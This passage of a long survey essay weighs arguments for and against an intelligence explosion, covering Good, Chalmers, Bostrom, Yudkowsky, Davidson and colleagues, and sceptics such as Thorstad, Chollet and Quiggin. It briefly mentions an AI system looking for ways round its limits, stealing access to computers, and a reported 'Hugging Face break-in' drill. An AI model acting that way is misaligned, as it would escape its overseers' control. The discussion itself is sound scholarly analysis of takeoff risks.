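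The most important objection for the singularity is to Hanson's assumption that people will copy minds long before they can improve them much. Bayesian Investor noted that slightly different assumptions about how far people could tweak brains would produce another scenario, probably one that is harder to analyse. Tom West similarly suggested in a comment on the Econlib review that the builders of ems would simply remove their self-awareness. Hanson replied that nobody knows of a part of the brain they could cut out to do this while keeping the rest working. West agreed, but could not imagine anyone achieving emulation without a vastly better understanding of every component of the brain, especially with an unlimited supply of emulated minds to experiment on. If West is right, people would soon be able to make emulations more intelligent, and Hanson's era of ordinary minds would be short.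 Otherwise, that era could last, at least as the ems experience time, and people would have to look beyond emulations for greater-than-human intelligence.

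## The case that self-improving AI would trigger it

The other proposed trigger is AI that becomes able to design its own successors. This argument is older than the detailed case for emulation and doesn't depend on brain scanning. But each generation has to improve on the last by enough to keep the process going, and the argument's defenders have focused mostly on that requirement.

### Good's argument and Chalmers's repair

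Good defined an "ultraintelligent" machine as one far better than any person at all intellectual activities. Designing machines is one of those activities, he argued, so an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than people can. An intelligence explosion would "unquestionably" follow, and the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention that people ever needed to make. Later writers often stop quoting Good there. A book excerpt on the reading site Bookmate includes the rest of the sentence, where he adds the condition that the machine be "docile enough" to tell people how to keep it under control.

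Good was more tentative about how to build an ultraintelligent machine. He thought people would first have to understand more about the brain, human thought, or both, and much of his article develops a theory of how groups of neurons might represent meaning. He expected the first ultraintelligent machine to contain "vast artificial neural circuitry", but he declined to guess the principles behind later machines, since ultraintelligent machines would design them.

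Chalmers argues that each machine could design a more intelligent successor. Suppose people design a machine more intelligent than themselves. It is better at design than they are, so it can design something more intelligent than anything they could. The machine is one of the things they could design, so it can design something more intelligent than itself. The same reasoning applies to its successor, and so on.

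Good's reasoning leaves the size of each step open, and an endless series of improvements can add up to very little if they shrink fast enough. Chalmers therefore requires a minimum step. He calls the first system more intelligent than any human AI₁, and its creator AI₀. If δ (delta) is the ratio of their intelligence, the argument runs:

1. If there is greater-than-human intelligence, there is an AI₁.
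2. Whenever there is an AIₙ, it will, absent defeaters, create an AIₙ₊₁ at least δ times as intelligent as itself.
3. Enough steps of this size lead to superintelligence.
4. So, if there is greater-than-human intelligence, there will be superintelligence, absent defeaters.

The third premise is safe if superintelligence means some fixed multiple of human intelligence, and Chalmers suggests 100 times. The second depends on the proportionality thesis, that design ability rises at least in proportion to intelligence. Suppose the best human engineers score 100 on some scale of intelligence and can build a system that scores 110. That system is 1.1 times as intelligent as its builders. The thesis implies that the best system it can build is at least 1.1 times as intelligent as the best they could build, which means a score of at least 121. The generation after that scores at least 133. Good's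 reasoning guarantees only that the system scoring 110 can build one that scores higher, and the new score could be as low as 110.1.

### Forty-nine generations, or never

If every generation is 10 per cent more intelligent than the last, intelligence after n generations is 1.1ⁿ times its starting level. It passes 100 times that level in generation 49, because ln 100 / ln 1.1 is about 48.3. Chalmers contrasts this with gains that halve each generation, from 10 per cent to 5 per cent to 2.5 per cent and so on. Intelligence is then multiplied by 1.1 × 1.05 × 1.025 × …, which never exceeds about 1.21.

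A slower decline in the gains gives a third result:

| Gain per generation | Total gain |
|---|---|
| 10%, 10%, 10%, 10% … | A hundredfold after 49 generations |
| 10%, 5%, 3.3%, 2.5% … (10% divided by the generation number) | A hundredfold after about 60 billion billion generations |
| 10%, 5%, 2.5%, 1.25% … (halving) | Never more than about 21% |

The middle row has no ceiling, but no physical process could complete that many generations. An intelligence explosion can therefore fail even if improvement never stops. McDermott used the halving kind of case as an objection, since a series of exponentially smaller increases reaches a limit. Chalmers replied that his argument stipulates a minimum step, so an opponent has to dispute the proportionality thesis itself.

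He defends the thesis partly by comparing people. The gap in design ability between Alan Turing and an average person is small on any scale that includes mice, yet Turing's work led to the computer and the average person's to nothing comparable. The example does suggest that a small advantage can have a large effect. But it concerns one exceptional person at one time, and the thesis needs the effect to recur in each generation, after earlier designers have taken the easier ideas. (Such diminishing returns are a main objection to the whole argument.)

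Nobody has a scale for checking the thesis, either. Chalmers concedes that for almost any scale on which the argument works, someone could devise another on which it fails. On a logarithmic scale, for instance, successive 10 per cent gains become equal additions, so each is a smaller fraction of the total than the last. He restricts the argument to scales that fit people's ordinary sense of how far apart two minds are. That is reasonable, but this sense comes from comparing people and animals, and may be a poor guide to systems far more intelligent than either.

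On the other hand, the thesis only has to hold for one type of system that people can build, and only for as many generations as it takes to reach superintelligence. 49 generations would take about 12 years at three months each, or nearly a century at two years each. Chalmers expects the generations to be short because the systems would run on hardware much faster than a brain.

### Programming ability in place of intelligence

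Some critics deny that intelligence is a single thing. Chalmers answers that the argument still works if there is what he calls a self-amplifying capacity, meaning that a system with more of it can also create systems with proportionately more of it. His example is programming ability. People can plausibly write programs that are better at programming than they are, and those programs could write still better ones.

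Let G(x) be how much of the capacity a system x has, and G′(x) the most that x can give to a system it creates. Two conditions make G self-amplifying, starting from people:

- People can create a system with more of the capacity than they have: G′(people) > G(people).
- Among the successively better systems that follow, a rise in G brings at least a proportionate rise in G′. If system a has more of the capacity than system b, then G′(a)/G′(b) ≥ G(a)/G(b).

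By the same induction as before, programming ability then rises to any given level, unless something stops the systems or their owners from using the ability they have.

Programs that could only write programs would not amount to much of a singularity, so Chalmers adds a second capacity, H, that people care about in its own right, such as scientific reasoning. H doesn't have to rise in proportion to G, as long as a large enough increase in G will eventually bring H to any given level. Suppose that a hundredfold gain in scientific reasoning required a thousandfold gain in programming ability. At 10 per cent a generation, that would take 73 generations, compared with 49 for a hundredfold gain in programming ability. Even this rather weak link between the two capacities would increase the number of generations by only about half.

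The link can also be indirect, since a system that is brilliant at programming might be no happier or wiser than its predecessors but better at building systems that are happier or wiser. Chalmers finds an explosion in the capacity for science more plausible than one in happiness, and leaves open how strong these correlations are. His version of the argument fits current AI systems fairly well, because their abilities are uneven and programming is one of the strongest.

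In principle, even a system much less intelligent than a person could start the process, if it could improve itself or design a better successor and the successor could do the same. As a theoretical example, Chalmers mentions the "Gödel machines" that the AI researcher Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed in 2003, though nobody had built one and the practical obstacles were large. Humanity is the only clear case he knows of a system that can amplify intelligence.

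### Why nobody would need to copy a brain

All this assumes that people can build the first human-level system. Chalmers's evolutionary argument is meant to show that they can do so without emulation. In its more careful form, the argument is that evolution produced human-level intelligence mechanically and without miracles, so engineers, who have foresight, should manage it much faster.

One objection is that evolution needed extraordinary luck, or a history too long and complicated for people to reproduce. Chalmers answers that an artificial process does not have to repeat hundreds of millions of years of life on Earth. It only has to be similar enough to produce something intelligent, perhaps by a quite different route. Octopuses are some evidence that intelligence is not a complete fluke, because they became clever on a branch of the animal kingdom that split from ours very early. Bostrom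 and Shulman's objection has less force here, because humans could have evolved on a planet without clever octopuses. Still, octopuses cannot do mathematics, so they are evidence only that the earlier steps towards human intelligence are fairly easy.

The AI researcher Igor Aleksander objected that nobody could design a system more intelligent than a human without complete self-knowledge and a complete psychology of human thought. But designers who use a search process need neither. In artificial evolution, a program varies and selects other programs, and in machine learning, a learning algorithm adjusts a system using examples. Either process can produce methods that its designers never thought of and may not understand. Chalmers thought both were possible routes to human-level AI, and doubted that anyone would reach it by writing the whole program by hand. Both processes are also extendible,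 unlike emulation.

The evolutionary argument does not show that any of this would be quick. In 2010 Chalmers acknowledged that every path to AI had proved surprisingly difficult, and that reasonable-looking forecasts had repeatedly failed. Machine learning has since advanced considerably, and it produced the systems behind the declarations of 2026 without anyone needing to copy a brain.

### How fast the process could go

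Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) turns the chain of generations into a continuous process with a speed:

rate of improvement in intelligence = optimisation power / recalcitrance

Optimisation power is the design effort that goes into improving the system, weighted by the quality of that effort. Recalcitrance is how much effort a given improvement takes. At first, people supply nearly all the effort. As the system improves, it does more of the work, and at a point Bostrom calls the crossover, it begins to contribute more than everyone else combined. From then on, optimisation power rises roughly in line with the system's intelligence.

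How fast intelligence then grows depends on recalcitrance. If recalcitrance stays constant, intelligence grows exponentially. If it doubles each time intelligence doubles, the extra difficulty cancels the extra effort, and intelligence rises by the same amount every year. If it halves each time intelligence doubles, intelligence grows faster than exponentially and, in theory, becomes infinite on a definite date, as in the speed explosion.

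Bostrom's own model behaves in the last of these ways. The philosopher David Thorstad writes in *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2024) that intelligence in the model doubles in 7.5 months, has grown a thousandfold by 17.9 months, and becomes infinite at 18. A thousandfold is about ten doublings, so the first takes 7.5 months and the other nine together take only about 10.4. Bostrom called a takeoff "fast" if it took minutes, hours or days and "moderate" if it took months or years. He thought one or the other was highly likely, partly because computers powerful enough for a superintelligence might already exist when someone found the right software. The equation is little more than a definition and would be true whether there was a fast takeoff or none, so any forecast has to come from evidence about recalcitrance.

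In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, Yudkowsky (2013) treats the same problem as one of investment and asks what return a system gets from using its intelligence to increase its intelligence. He introduces the question with the example of the first artificial nuclear reactor, which Enrico Fermi's team ran in Chicago in December 1942. Each neutron in the reactor led to k further neutrons on average. Fermi's team raised k to 1.0006, and the reaction doubled every two minutes until they shut it down 28 minutes later.

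The reaction was this slow because about 0.6 per cent of the neutrons came late, from the decay of short-lived products of earlier fissions. Without them, k would have been 0.9946, and the reaction would have died out. If k had been 1.0006 without the late neutrons, the reaction would have doubled every tenth of a second. So the same return can produce very different speeds, depending on how long it takes to arrive. Yudkowsky says he is not arguing by analogy, since uranium isn't intelligent. He also notes that, unlike uranium, which does not push the control rods back out, an intelligent system may look for ways round whatever limits it.

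He describes three possible outcomes for AI. In the "intelligence fizzle", k is below one. If the return on work w is only its logarithm, a system that starts with 1,000 units of work gains about 6.9 units, and reinvesting them raises its return by only 0.007. People might then be able to build an artificial John von Neumann but find it wasn't worth the cost.

In the "intelligence combustion", k is slightly above one, as it arguably is for the world economy, which has grown roughly exponentially for decades. AI systems would gradually take over more of the economy's mental work and growth would speed up, but each system would contribute only a tiny share. Yudkowsky attributes roughly this view to Hanson. The two argued about it in 2008, and their exchanges were later published as *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013).

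In the "intelligence explosion", k is well above one and the returns come quickly. An AI system rewrites its own software, or buys or steals access to far more computers, without waiting for anyone to build a factory. Yudkowsky leans towards this outcome. He argues that people have never reinvested the gains from farming, science and computing in larger brains or faster neurons, whereas an AI system could do the equivalent. He adds that evolution did not take ten times as long to get from *Homo erectus* to *Homo sapiens* as from *Australopithecus* to *Homo erectus*, so large gains in intelligence did not become exponentially harder. He calls this argument "incredibly oversimplified", and it is also doubtful how well a problem's difficulty for natural selection predicts its difficulty for engineers.

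In his summary of the report, Yudkowsky takes the growth of our ancestors' brains as evidence that extra brain tissue brought increasing benefits to survival and reproduction, probably because the wiring was improving. He says this growth is not direct evidence of how intelligence scales with brain size. The report leaves the size of the returns as an open problem. Yudkowsky wanted each side to write down the return curve it assumed, so that historical evidence could count against it.

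### Software, chips and factories

Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill (2025), in *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion*, give a more concrete account of where the returns would come from and how long they would take. They distinguish three feedback loops in AI development:

| Loop | What AI systems would do | Main delay |
|---|---|---|
| Software | Improve training algorithms, data and ways of using a trained model | About three months to train a new leading model |
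| Chip technology | Take over research and design at companies such as Nvidia, TSMC and ASML | Many months to change factories and print enough of the new chips |
| Chip production | Build and run chip factories with robots, starting from the mines | Years to build a factory |

Davidson and colleagues expect AI systems to take over AI research first, then chip design, then chip production. AI research happens entirely on computers, and AI companies can collect data on every step of their own researchers' work. Chip design is harder to train a system on because most chip designers work elsewhere and much of their knowledge passes from master to apprentice. Chip production also needs advanced robots, and AI has progressed slowly in robotics.

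An intelligence explosion could run on the software loop alone, on the software and chip technology loops together, or on all three loops. Davidson and colleagues call the last a "full-stack" explosion. They think software alone is about as likely as not to keep progress accelerating, and that all three loops together are about 90 per cent likely to, leaving aside human obstacles such as regulation. An intelligence explosion could therefore still happen if the software loop were too weak on its own, though a sudden one would be less likely.

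They describe three scenarios that they find fairly plausible. In the gradual one, better software and chip design are not enough to start an explosion. It begins at about the pace of AI progress in 2020 to 2024, then speeds up as robots build more factories. In the bumpy one, software improves quickly until the gain is equivalent to about a thousandfold increase in the computing power used to develop AI, then slows down. They estimate that this gain would be about as large as the step between OpenAI's language models GPT-3 and GPT-4. Progress speeds up again only when the slower loops take over. In the rapid one, software improvements are equivalent to at least a millionfold increase in computing power within months, and the resulting AI systems shorten the delays in the other two loops before progress has noticeably slowed.

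Even the rapid scenario is slower than Bostrom's fast takeoff, which Davidson and colleagues now think very unlikely because computing power is limited and a new model takes months to train. They add that the latest language models are arguably already human-level by the standards of the earlier discussion, and superintelligence has not followed. The training delay is a strong argument against a takeoff in hours, but it is weaker if developers can greatly improve a model after its main training, since those improvements take much less time.

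### The sudden version and the gentle one

The sudden version still has defenders, including Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, who restated it in *II. From AGI to Superintelligence*, a chapter of his 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness*. He lists several possible bottlenecks, including limited computing power for experiments and the growing difficulty of finding better algorithms, but thinks none is certain to slow progress. He argues that automated AI research would first produce superintelligence, which would then solve robotics and transform other sciences within years.

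*The Gentle Singularity*, which Altman published in June 2025, gives a calmer account, in which "the takeoff has started" but the singularity "happens bit by bit". He expected that people in the 2030s would still love their families and swim in lakes. Kahn (2025), in *Past the event horizon?*, reported fierce arguments on social media about Altman's claim that humanity was past the event horizon. As evidence for the takeoff, Altman wrote that scientists described themselves as two or three times as productive as before AI, and that the same tools could help people do AI research faster. He also expected physical loops. People might have to make the first million humanoid robots in the old way, but those robots could then run the whole supply chain and build more robots, chip factories and data centres.

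From any point on Altman's exponential curve, the path ahead looks vertical and the path behind looks flat, so no date on it is special. That makes it odd to say that the takeoff has started, or to add, as he did in July 2026, that we are now in the singularity. Elsewhere in the essay, Altman imagines AI systems doing a decade of research in a year, or even a month. A tenfold rise in the pace of research might happen smoothly, but it would depart from the old exponential and could easily feel sudden to people living through it.

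Both versions lead to superintelligence, so they differ mainly in what people would see beforehand. In the sudden version, AI systems improve very quickly while the world's stock of chips hardly changes. The leading company's systems do more of the research than its rivals' systems can, so its lead grows. Davidson and colleagues think power could become concentrated in one country or even one company, most likely in the United States, where most of the computing power is. Figures for employment, energy use and economic growth might change little until superintelligence had arrived.

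In a gradual explosion that depends on all three loops, outsiders would have more warning, because mines, power stations and chip factories would have to multiply before AI systems became far more capable than people. Rivals would also have time to catch up. Davidson and colleagues think that China and the Gulf states would be more likely to play a large part, because they can expand heavy industry quickly, and that power would be spread more widely. Altman expects people to keep adapting, as they did after the Industrial Revolution, but a sudden explosion would give them much less time.

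A good test would come once AI systems did all the research at a leading company. If each advance then arrived sooner than the last while the supply of chips stayed about the same, the sudden version would look right. If progress jumped once and then slowed, the software loop would be too weak to sustain an explosion by itself. Gradual acceleration would still be possible, but finding out might take years because new chip factories would have to be built first.

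## The case against any singularity

Both the sudden and gradual versions of an intelligence explosion assume that AI systems will keep improving until they are far more intelligent than people. Sceptics doubt this for very different reasons, and a good answer to one objection may not answer another. Chalmers sorted the possible obstacles by the part of his argument they would block. An explosion needs a capacity that amplifies itself, other capacities that rise with it, and somebody who puts them to use.

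| Obstacle | How it would prevent an explosion | Chalmers's view |
|---|---|---|
| Structural | Intelligence is already near its limit, people cannot build anything more intelligent than themselves, or the gains shrink with each generation | Shrinking gains are the most serious of these, but not decisive |
| Correlation | One ability, such as programming, improves itself but other abilities don't follow | An open question, though he expects enough of them to follow |
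| Manifestation | People or AI systems could continue the process but don't, because of a disaster, a lack of resources, a lack of interest or a ban | The most serious obstacle, especially where motives are concerned |

Chalmers wanted opponents to say which obstacle they had in mind. Among the 26 commentaries a journal published on his paper in 2012, he found only three by outright sceptics that engaged with his premises in detail.

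### The trouble with multiplying intelligence

Someone who says a machine could be 100 times as intelligent as a person assumes that intelligence is a single quantity. The best evidence for this comes from human test scores. People who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on others, and many psychologists explain this by a general factor they call g. Some researchers think g is an artefact of the statistics. Even if it is real, it describes how abilities go together in people, who all have much the same kind of brain. The same abilities might not go together in an AI system, which could be very good at calculation but bad at judging character.

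Chalmers's argument from programming ability largely meets this objection, because it requires only one capacity that amplifies itself. But the argument then no longer implies that everything people call intelligence will rise together. He admits that it is "a substantive open question" which abilities would rise with programming. The philosopher Daniel Dennett objected that any measure people devise would be so human-centred that it would distort what it measured. Chalmers replied that such a measure would at least capture something people care about, so a huge rise on it would still matter.

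Another philosopher, Selmer Bringsjord, tied levels of intelligence to classes of computation. Ordinary computers are equivalent to Turing machines, the standard mathematical model of a computer. No Turing machine can by itself create a system that computes more than Turing machines can, so he concluded that ordinary AI could never lead to superintelligence. Chalmers answered that mice, apes and Einstein may all belong to the same class, so intelligence could still increase greatly within it.

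Other critics object to the word "singularity". The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, in *Sorry, Sam and Elon, we have not reached the Singularity*, complained that, as far as he knew, none of the executives who had announced a singularity had defined it. He tried several definitions and found that events met none of them. Employers who had boasted of replacing staff with AI were hiring again, nobody had merged with a machine, and people could still switch the systems off. He dismissed the Hugging Face break-in as a drill, because a person at OpenAI had launched it without the usual safeguards. This is a good case against the announcements, but it leaves open whether a singularity will happen later.

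A listener at one of Chalmers's talks complained on the website of the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies that Chalmers had refused to define even "AI", though his published paper does define its terms. The conceptual objection is strongest against people who switch between meanings of "singularity". A literal singularity would be an infinity, which physics rules out. People who use the word as a metaphor for very fast progress have to say what kind of growth they expect and why the evidence favours it over slower kinds.

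### Curves that bend

In their standard textbook on AI, Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig observe that technologies tend to follow S-curves, with slow early progress, then rapid progress, then a levelling off. (Russell nevertheless takes the possibility of an intelligence explosion seriously.) The simplest S-curve is the logistic curve, on which the growth rate falls in proportion to how much of the ceiling the technology has used up:

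growth rate = k × (1 − current level / ceiling)

Here k is the initial growth rate. A technology at 1 per cent of its ceiling grows at 99 per cent of that rate, and one at 10 per cent of its ceiling still grows at 90 per cent. Early data therefore look almost exactly exponential whether or not a ceiling exists.

Thorstad, citing the physicist Theodore Modis, gives the example of world population, which rose from 1.6 billion in 1900 to 4 billion in 1975. In a well-known 1960 model that extended the accelerating trend, the population would become infinite by 2026. Growth slowed instead, and Thorstad cites a forecast that the population will level off at around 11 billion by 2100.

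Kurzweil answers that when progress in one technology levels off, another takes over. The economist John Quiggin described this argument in his 2005 review of Kurzweil's book, reposted in *The Singularity has been postponed* (2026). Integrated circuits had replaced separate transistors, which had replaced vacuum tubes, and Kurzweil expected quantum devices to come next. Quiggin noted that the chip industry's plans covered only two or three more generations, enough for perhaps a hundredfold increase in computing power. A typical chip then had hundreds of millions of transistors. By 2022 the best had 114 billion, so the industry got past at least some of the limits it could see in 2005.

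Structural objections like these don't establish where the ceiling is. An S-curve that levelled off at 100 times human intelligence would still produce superintelligence. Chalmers thinks it would be surprising if evolution had recently reached the upper limit of possible intelligence. He also considers whether human minds are at a local peak, where every small change makes them worse, and replies that designers can jump to a distant design that evolution could never have reached in small steps. These arguments make a ceiling at the human level unlikely, but they don't show how far above that level it is.

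### The complexity brake

In "The Singularity Isn't Near", a 2011 article for *MIT Technology Review*, Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen and computer scientist Mark Greaves argued that progress slows as scientists study a natural system more deeply, because they need more specialised knowledge and more complicated theories. They called this the "complexity brake". Faster computers would not produce human-level AI without the right software, and they thought that writing it required a detailed scientific understanding of human cognition. They saw no sign in neuroscience of the accelerating progress that a singularity by 2045 would need.

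Kurzweil replied that the brain's design can't be as complicated as it looks, because the instructions for building it fit in the genome, which he estimated at about 50 million bytes after compression. But a short set of instructions can produce something very hard to understand, especially when growth and experience determine much of the result.

Machine learning later provided a better reply to the claim that AI has to wait for a science of human thought. Developers trained systems with impressive abilities without first working out how people think. Noah Smith (2026), in *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?*, quotes the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, who points out that in 2023 a leading model could not reliably add four-digit numbers. By the autumn of 2026, according to Patel, an AI system had solved one of the Millennium Prize problems, a famous set of hard problems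 in mathematics, in 88 hours. Mathematics is only one field, but the example does count against the claim.

The brake still applies to projects that do depend on understanding the brain, such as Kurzweil's plan to reverse-engineer it. Making an emulated person more intelligent probably also requires that understanding, unless trial and error is enough.

### Intelligence outside the brain

In a 2017 essay on the implausibility of an intelligence explosion, the AI researcher François Chollet argued that defenders of the idea overlook how much intelligence depends on things outside the brain. In his view, a human brain is specialised for a human life and achieves very little without a body, an upbringing and other people. Most of what people can do, he argued, comes from language, books, tools and institutions that no single brain invented. He added that most people with exceptionally high IQs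 accomplish nothing exceptional, so even a much better brain would soon be limited by its surroundings.

Chollet concluded that no individual mind designs a mind better than itself, and that civilisation does this work over generations. Civilisation already improves itself, and so does science, where better instruments and theories help researchers find still better ones. Yet by his reckoning, science has used an exponentially growing supply of people and money to produce roughly steady progress. In Chalmers's terms, Chollet sees two structural obstacles, failure to take off for any single mind and diminishing returns for the whole system.

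Chalmers had answered similar objections in 2012 from two commentators, one stressing the body and the other culture. He replied that if intelligence needs these things, builders can include them by giving an AI system a robotic body and a society of other intelligent systems. Language models have since partly met the need for culture in another way, by learning from an enormous stock of human writing. But Chollet could accept all that and still say that an AI society would improve only as fast as it could run experiments, build equipment and settle arguments. The disagreement would then be about whether millions of fast artificial researchers would be held to anything like the pace of human science, and his argument from individual brains cannot settle that.

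Hanson, by contrast, thought Chalmers's conclusion was too weak to be interesting, because cultural development and the Flynn effect (the rise in average IQ scores by about three points per decade) would bring arbitrarily large gains in intelligence anyway. Chalmers replied that at this rate IQ would rise 90 points in 300 years, which might take people past today's most intelligent humans but would be a far smaller gain than the difference between a mouse and a person.

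### Thorstad's objections to growth

After a talk Chalmers gave at Berkeley, a teacher in the audience suggested a parody of Good's argument. Suppose people trained a superteacher, better at teaching than anyone alive. Training teachers is a kind of teaching, so the superteacher could train an even better one, and a "teaching explosion" would follow. Nobody expects this. Pupils' brains have limited capacity, and a teacher who is 10 per cent better probably won't produce pupils who are 10 per cent better at teaching. AI design may differ from teaching in both respects, but Good's reasoning alone can't establish that.

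Thorstad grants for the sake of argument that general intelligence is a coherent idea and that machines may come close to the human level, but he doubts the growth that is supposed to follow. Even a doubling of intelligence every two years would be too slow for most models of an intelligence explosion, which assume faster than exponential growth and need it to continue for a long time. He considers such growth so implausible in advance that only very strong evidence could support it. This objection seems fair against Bostrom's model, in which intelligence becomes infinite after 18 months, but it has less force against Chalmers, who allows decades for each stage.

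Thorstad's best-supported objection is that good ideas become harder to find. He compares research to fishing in a pond that is never restocked, where the easy fish are caught first and those that remain are deeper and harder to fool. American regulators approved more than forty new drugs for every billion dollars of inflation-adjusted research spending in the 1950s, but fewer than one in the 2000s. Thorstad also cites a finding that the amount of research needed to sustain Moore's law grew 18-fold between 1971 and 2014. He argues that AI researchers would face the same difficulty because it comes from the problem, whoever works on it.

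The figure for chips is weaker evidence against a singularity than it looks. Chip capacity doubled about twenty times in that period, so each doubling took only around 15 per cent more research than the one before. To stop Solomonoff's speed explosion from running away, each doubling would have to take twice as much research as the last. The figure shows diminishing returns, but it doesn't show that they are steep enough to prevent an explosion.

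Thorstad next argues that bottlenecks could slow growth. If nine-tenths of a process becomes infinitely fast and the rest stays the same, the whole process becomes only ten times faster. He thinks some parts of AI development, such as mining materials and building factories, will probably be hard to speed up much. He first says that a single bottleneck is enough to slow growth, but in his summary he says it is enough to "halt" an intelligence explosion. His arithmetic supports only the milder claim, and a tenfold speed-up that lasted several years could still advance AI a great deal.

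He also cites physical limits. The transistors on the best chips are only about ten times as wide as an atom, and chips overheat if too much power goes through them. Chalmers had accepted that most feedback loops in nature run out of some resource, but he thought the foreseeable supply of energy would last for many generations of AI systems, which would probably find new ways to exploit it. Neither of them estimates how much intelligence the available resources could support.

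Thorstad's last objection is that intelligence grows much more slowly than the computing power behind it. The number of transistors on the best chips rose from 3,500 in 1972 to 114 billion in 2022, but few would say computers became 33 million times more intelligent. He cites a study that found exponential increases in computing power and only linear gains in chess, Go, protein folding, weather forecasting and oil reservoir modelling.

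For chess and Go, this result depends on the scale. Both games use Elo ratings, on which an extra 400 points multiplies a player's odds against a given opponent by about ten, so a steady rise in rating means exponential growth in the odds of winning. Chalmers acknowledged that the choice of scale was a weak point in his own argument, and it is a weak point in Thorstad's as well.

Thorstad challenged his opponents to find a plausible measure of performance that grows exponentially, and said that nobody had yet done so. In 2025 the research organisation METR proposed measuring the length of the tasks, mostly in software, that AI systems could complete with a 50% success rate. Length here means the time a skilled person would need, and it had doubled about every seven months since 2019. This meets his challenge as worded, though a system that can do eight-hour tasks isn't obviously eight times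 as intelligent as one that can do one-hour tasks.

### His case against Chalmers and Bostrom

Thorstad objects that Chalmers's comparison of Turing with an average person comes from the very beginning of computing, when the easy ideas were still available. He also argues that it confuses intelligence with design ability, since many of Turing's contemporaries were more intelligent than Turing but far less able to design intelligent systems. Chalmers could restate the example purely in terms of design ability, but the machines Turing designed had no obvious ability to design anything. Thorstad seems right about the example. AI systems that write software would be a better one, if the gains lasted for many generations.

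Thorstad examines Bostrom's reasons for expecting rapid progress once human-level AI exists, and finds some of them plausible but modest. After the first brain emulation, programmers might simplify its model of the neurons so that it ran faster, or emulate other people. Thorstad agrees that the first improvements could come quickly, but he sees no reason to expect them to lead all the way to superintelligence, and Bostrom himself expected diminishing returns from such improvements. Training a system on the whole Library of Congress would also help, but humanity already has that library and has gained only limited abilities from it. Bostrom also suggests that one clever software insight might produce superintelligence, but Thorstad thinks this just restates the hope without supporting it.

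Bostrom and Thorstad also disagree about recalcitrance. In Bostrom's model, recalcitrance halves whenever intelligence, I, doubles, so the rate of improvement is I / (1/I) = I². He supports this assumption with the history of computing. If capacity doubled every 18 months under constant effort, each additional unit of capacity must have become easier to add. Thorstad replies that effort rose eighteenfold and that capacity is not intelligence. He concludes that recalcitrance has been rising for both hardware and intelligence.

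For hardware, this doesn't follow. Thorstad defines recalcitrance as the effort per unit of improvement, but his eighteenfold figure measures effort per doubling. The twentieth doubling adds about half a million times as many transistors as the first, so the effort per transistor fell enormously even though the effort per doubling rose. His conclusion about intelligence can still be right, but it depends almost entirely on his claim that intelligence grows much more slowly than hardware, which again depends on the scale used to measure intelligence.

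In *Rebooting the Singularity*, Kirk-Giannini and Davidson respond to recent philosophical criticism partly by distinguishing a weak version of the singularity hypothesis from a strong one. They think the weak version is much easier to defend and nearly as worrying for AI safety. They also use evidence about machine learning to argue that even strong growth is plausible. Thorstad leaves room for the first reply, since he accepts that diminishing returns may not severely threaten research that goes only a little beyond present knowledge. His case is much stronger against superintelligence than against an AI system somewhat more intelligent than any human.

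When Kirk-Giannini announced the paper on the Effective Altruism Forum, a commenter objected to counting every copy of an AI system as an additional researcher. Kirk-Giannini asked readers to imagine copying Ava, a talented researcher at a leading company. Her copies could retrain and have new ideas, while a company hiring more people from a limited pool would have to accept less and less able researchers. The commenter agreed that a few Avas would help roughly in proportion to their number, but thought that a company staffed entirely by Avas would share all her blind spots. Both points seem right, and the shared blind spots matter more as the number of copies grows.

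### AI as a normal technology

Some sceptics focus less on how capable AI becomes than on how quickly it changes the rest of the world. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor gave the best-known version of this view in their 2025 essay "AI as Normal Technology". They compare AI to earlier general-purpose technologies such as electricity, which took decades to transform the economy because factories and other organisations had to change how they worked.

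In *What will be left for us to work on?*, a 2026 keynote to machine-learning researchers, Narayanan said this framework was correct unless a discontinuity occurred, for example through recursive self-improvement. He took that possibility seriously, but argued that no laboratory milestone would suddenly put everyone out of work. With this exception, the framework is an argument that the rest of society would change more slowly than the technology, and no longer an argument against an intelligence explosion. Chalmers's list of obstacles has no obvious place for such an argument.

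Economists have several reasons to agree. *AI anxiety* (2026), an article in the newsletter *Faster, Please!*, noted that fewer than one in five American business establishments were using AI. Large organisations have to retrain staff, redesign their work and satisfy regulators before they see much benefit. If AI makes some services very cheap, people will spend more of their income on things that still take human time, such as education and health care, and slow progress there will hold down overall growth. The economist Charles Jones compares the economy to a system of pipes in which the narrowest limits the flow. The same newsletter's *AI's phony war?* (2026) reports that the Nobel-winning economist Daron Acemoglu expects AI to add only about 0.07 percentage points a year to productivity growth.

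Forecasts like Acemoglu's assume realistic rates of adoption for AI as economists know it, so they are of little use for predicting what would happen if AI systems became more intelligent than everyone. Greater-than-human intelligence also does not depend on a booming economy, because AI companies could develop it while most businesses had hardly changed. The economy does affect whether AI companies can pay for the next generation of systems, and it affects the slower feedback loops, which need chip factories and power stations.

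Quiggin's main argument is about that money. In *The singularity and the knife-edge* (2026), he asks how much more computation people buy when its price falls, which economists call the price elasticity of demand. If the elasticity is below one, total spending on computation falls as it gets cheaper. If it stays above one, spending keeps rising and computation eventually takes over the economy. Suppose the price falls a hundredfold:

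| Elasticity | Increase in computation bought | Change in total spending |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | About 40-fold | Falls by 60% |
| 1 | 100-fold | None |
| 1.2 | About 250-fold | Rises 2.5-fold |

Quiggin writes that the elasticity has been so close to one for decades that information technology's share of the economy has stayed roughly constant. An elasticity slightly above one would lead to the opposite future from one slightly below it, hence the knife-edge.

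Quiggin describes two outcomes. If superintelligent agents are developed, AI will grow so fast that it takes over the economy. Otherwise, AI will transform some fields, such as coding and mathematics, but change most others little, and investors will lose most of the money they have put into data centres. The second outcome is what Chalmers calls a correlation obstacle, in which enormous gains in a few abilities don't spread to others. In November 2026 Quiggin found this outcome "a bit more plausible", but added that nobody could tell for sure. His argument shows how an AI boom could run out of money, but it can't rule out superintelligence, because superintelligent agents would themselves change the demand for computation.

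The philosopher Dan Williams (2026), in *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct*, observes that predictions about superintelligence combine a claim about AI's direction with one about speed and scale. Most of the economic objections concern speed and scale. Someone can accept them all and still expect AI research to become largely automated.

### Deciding not to

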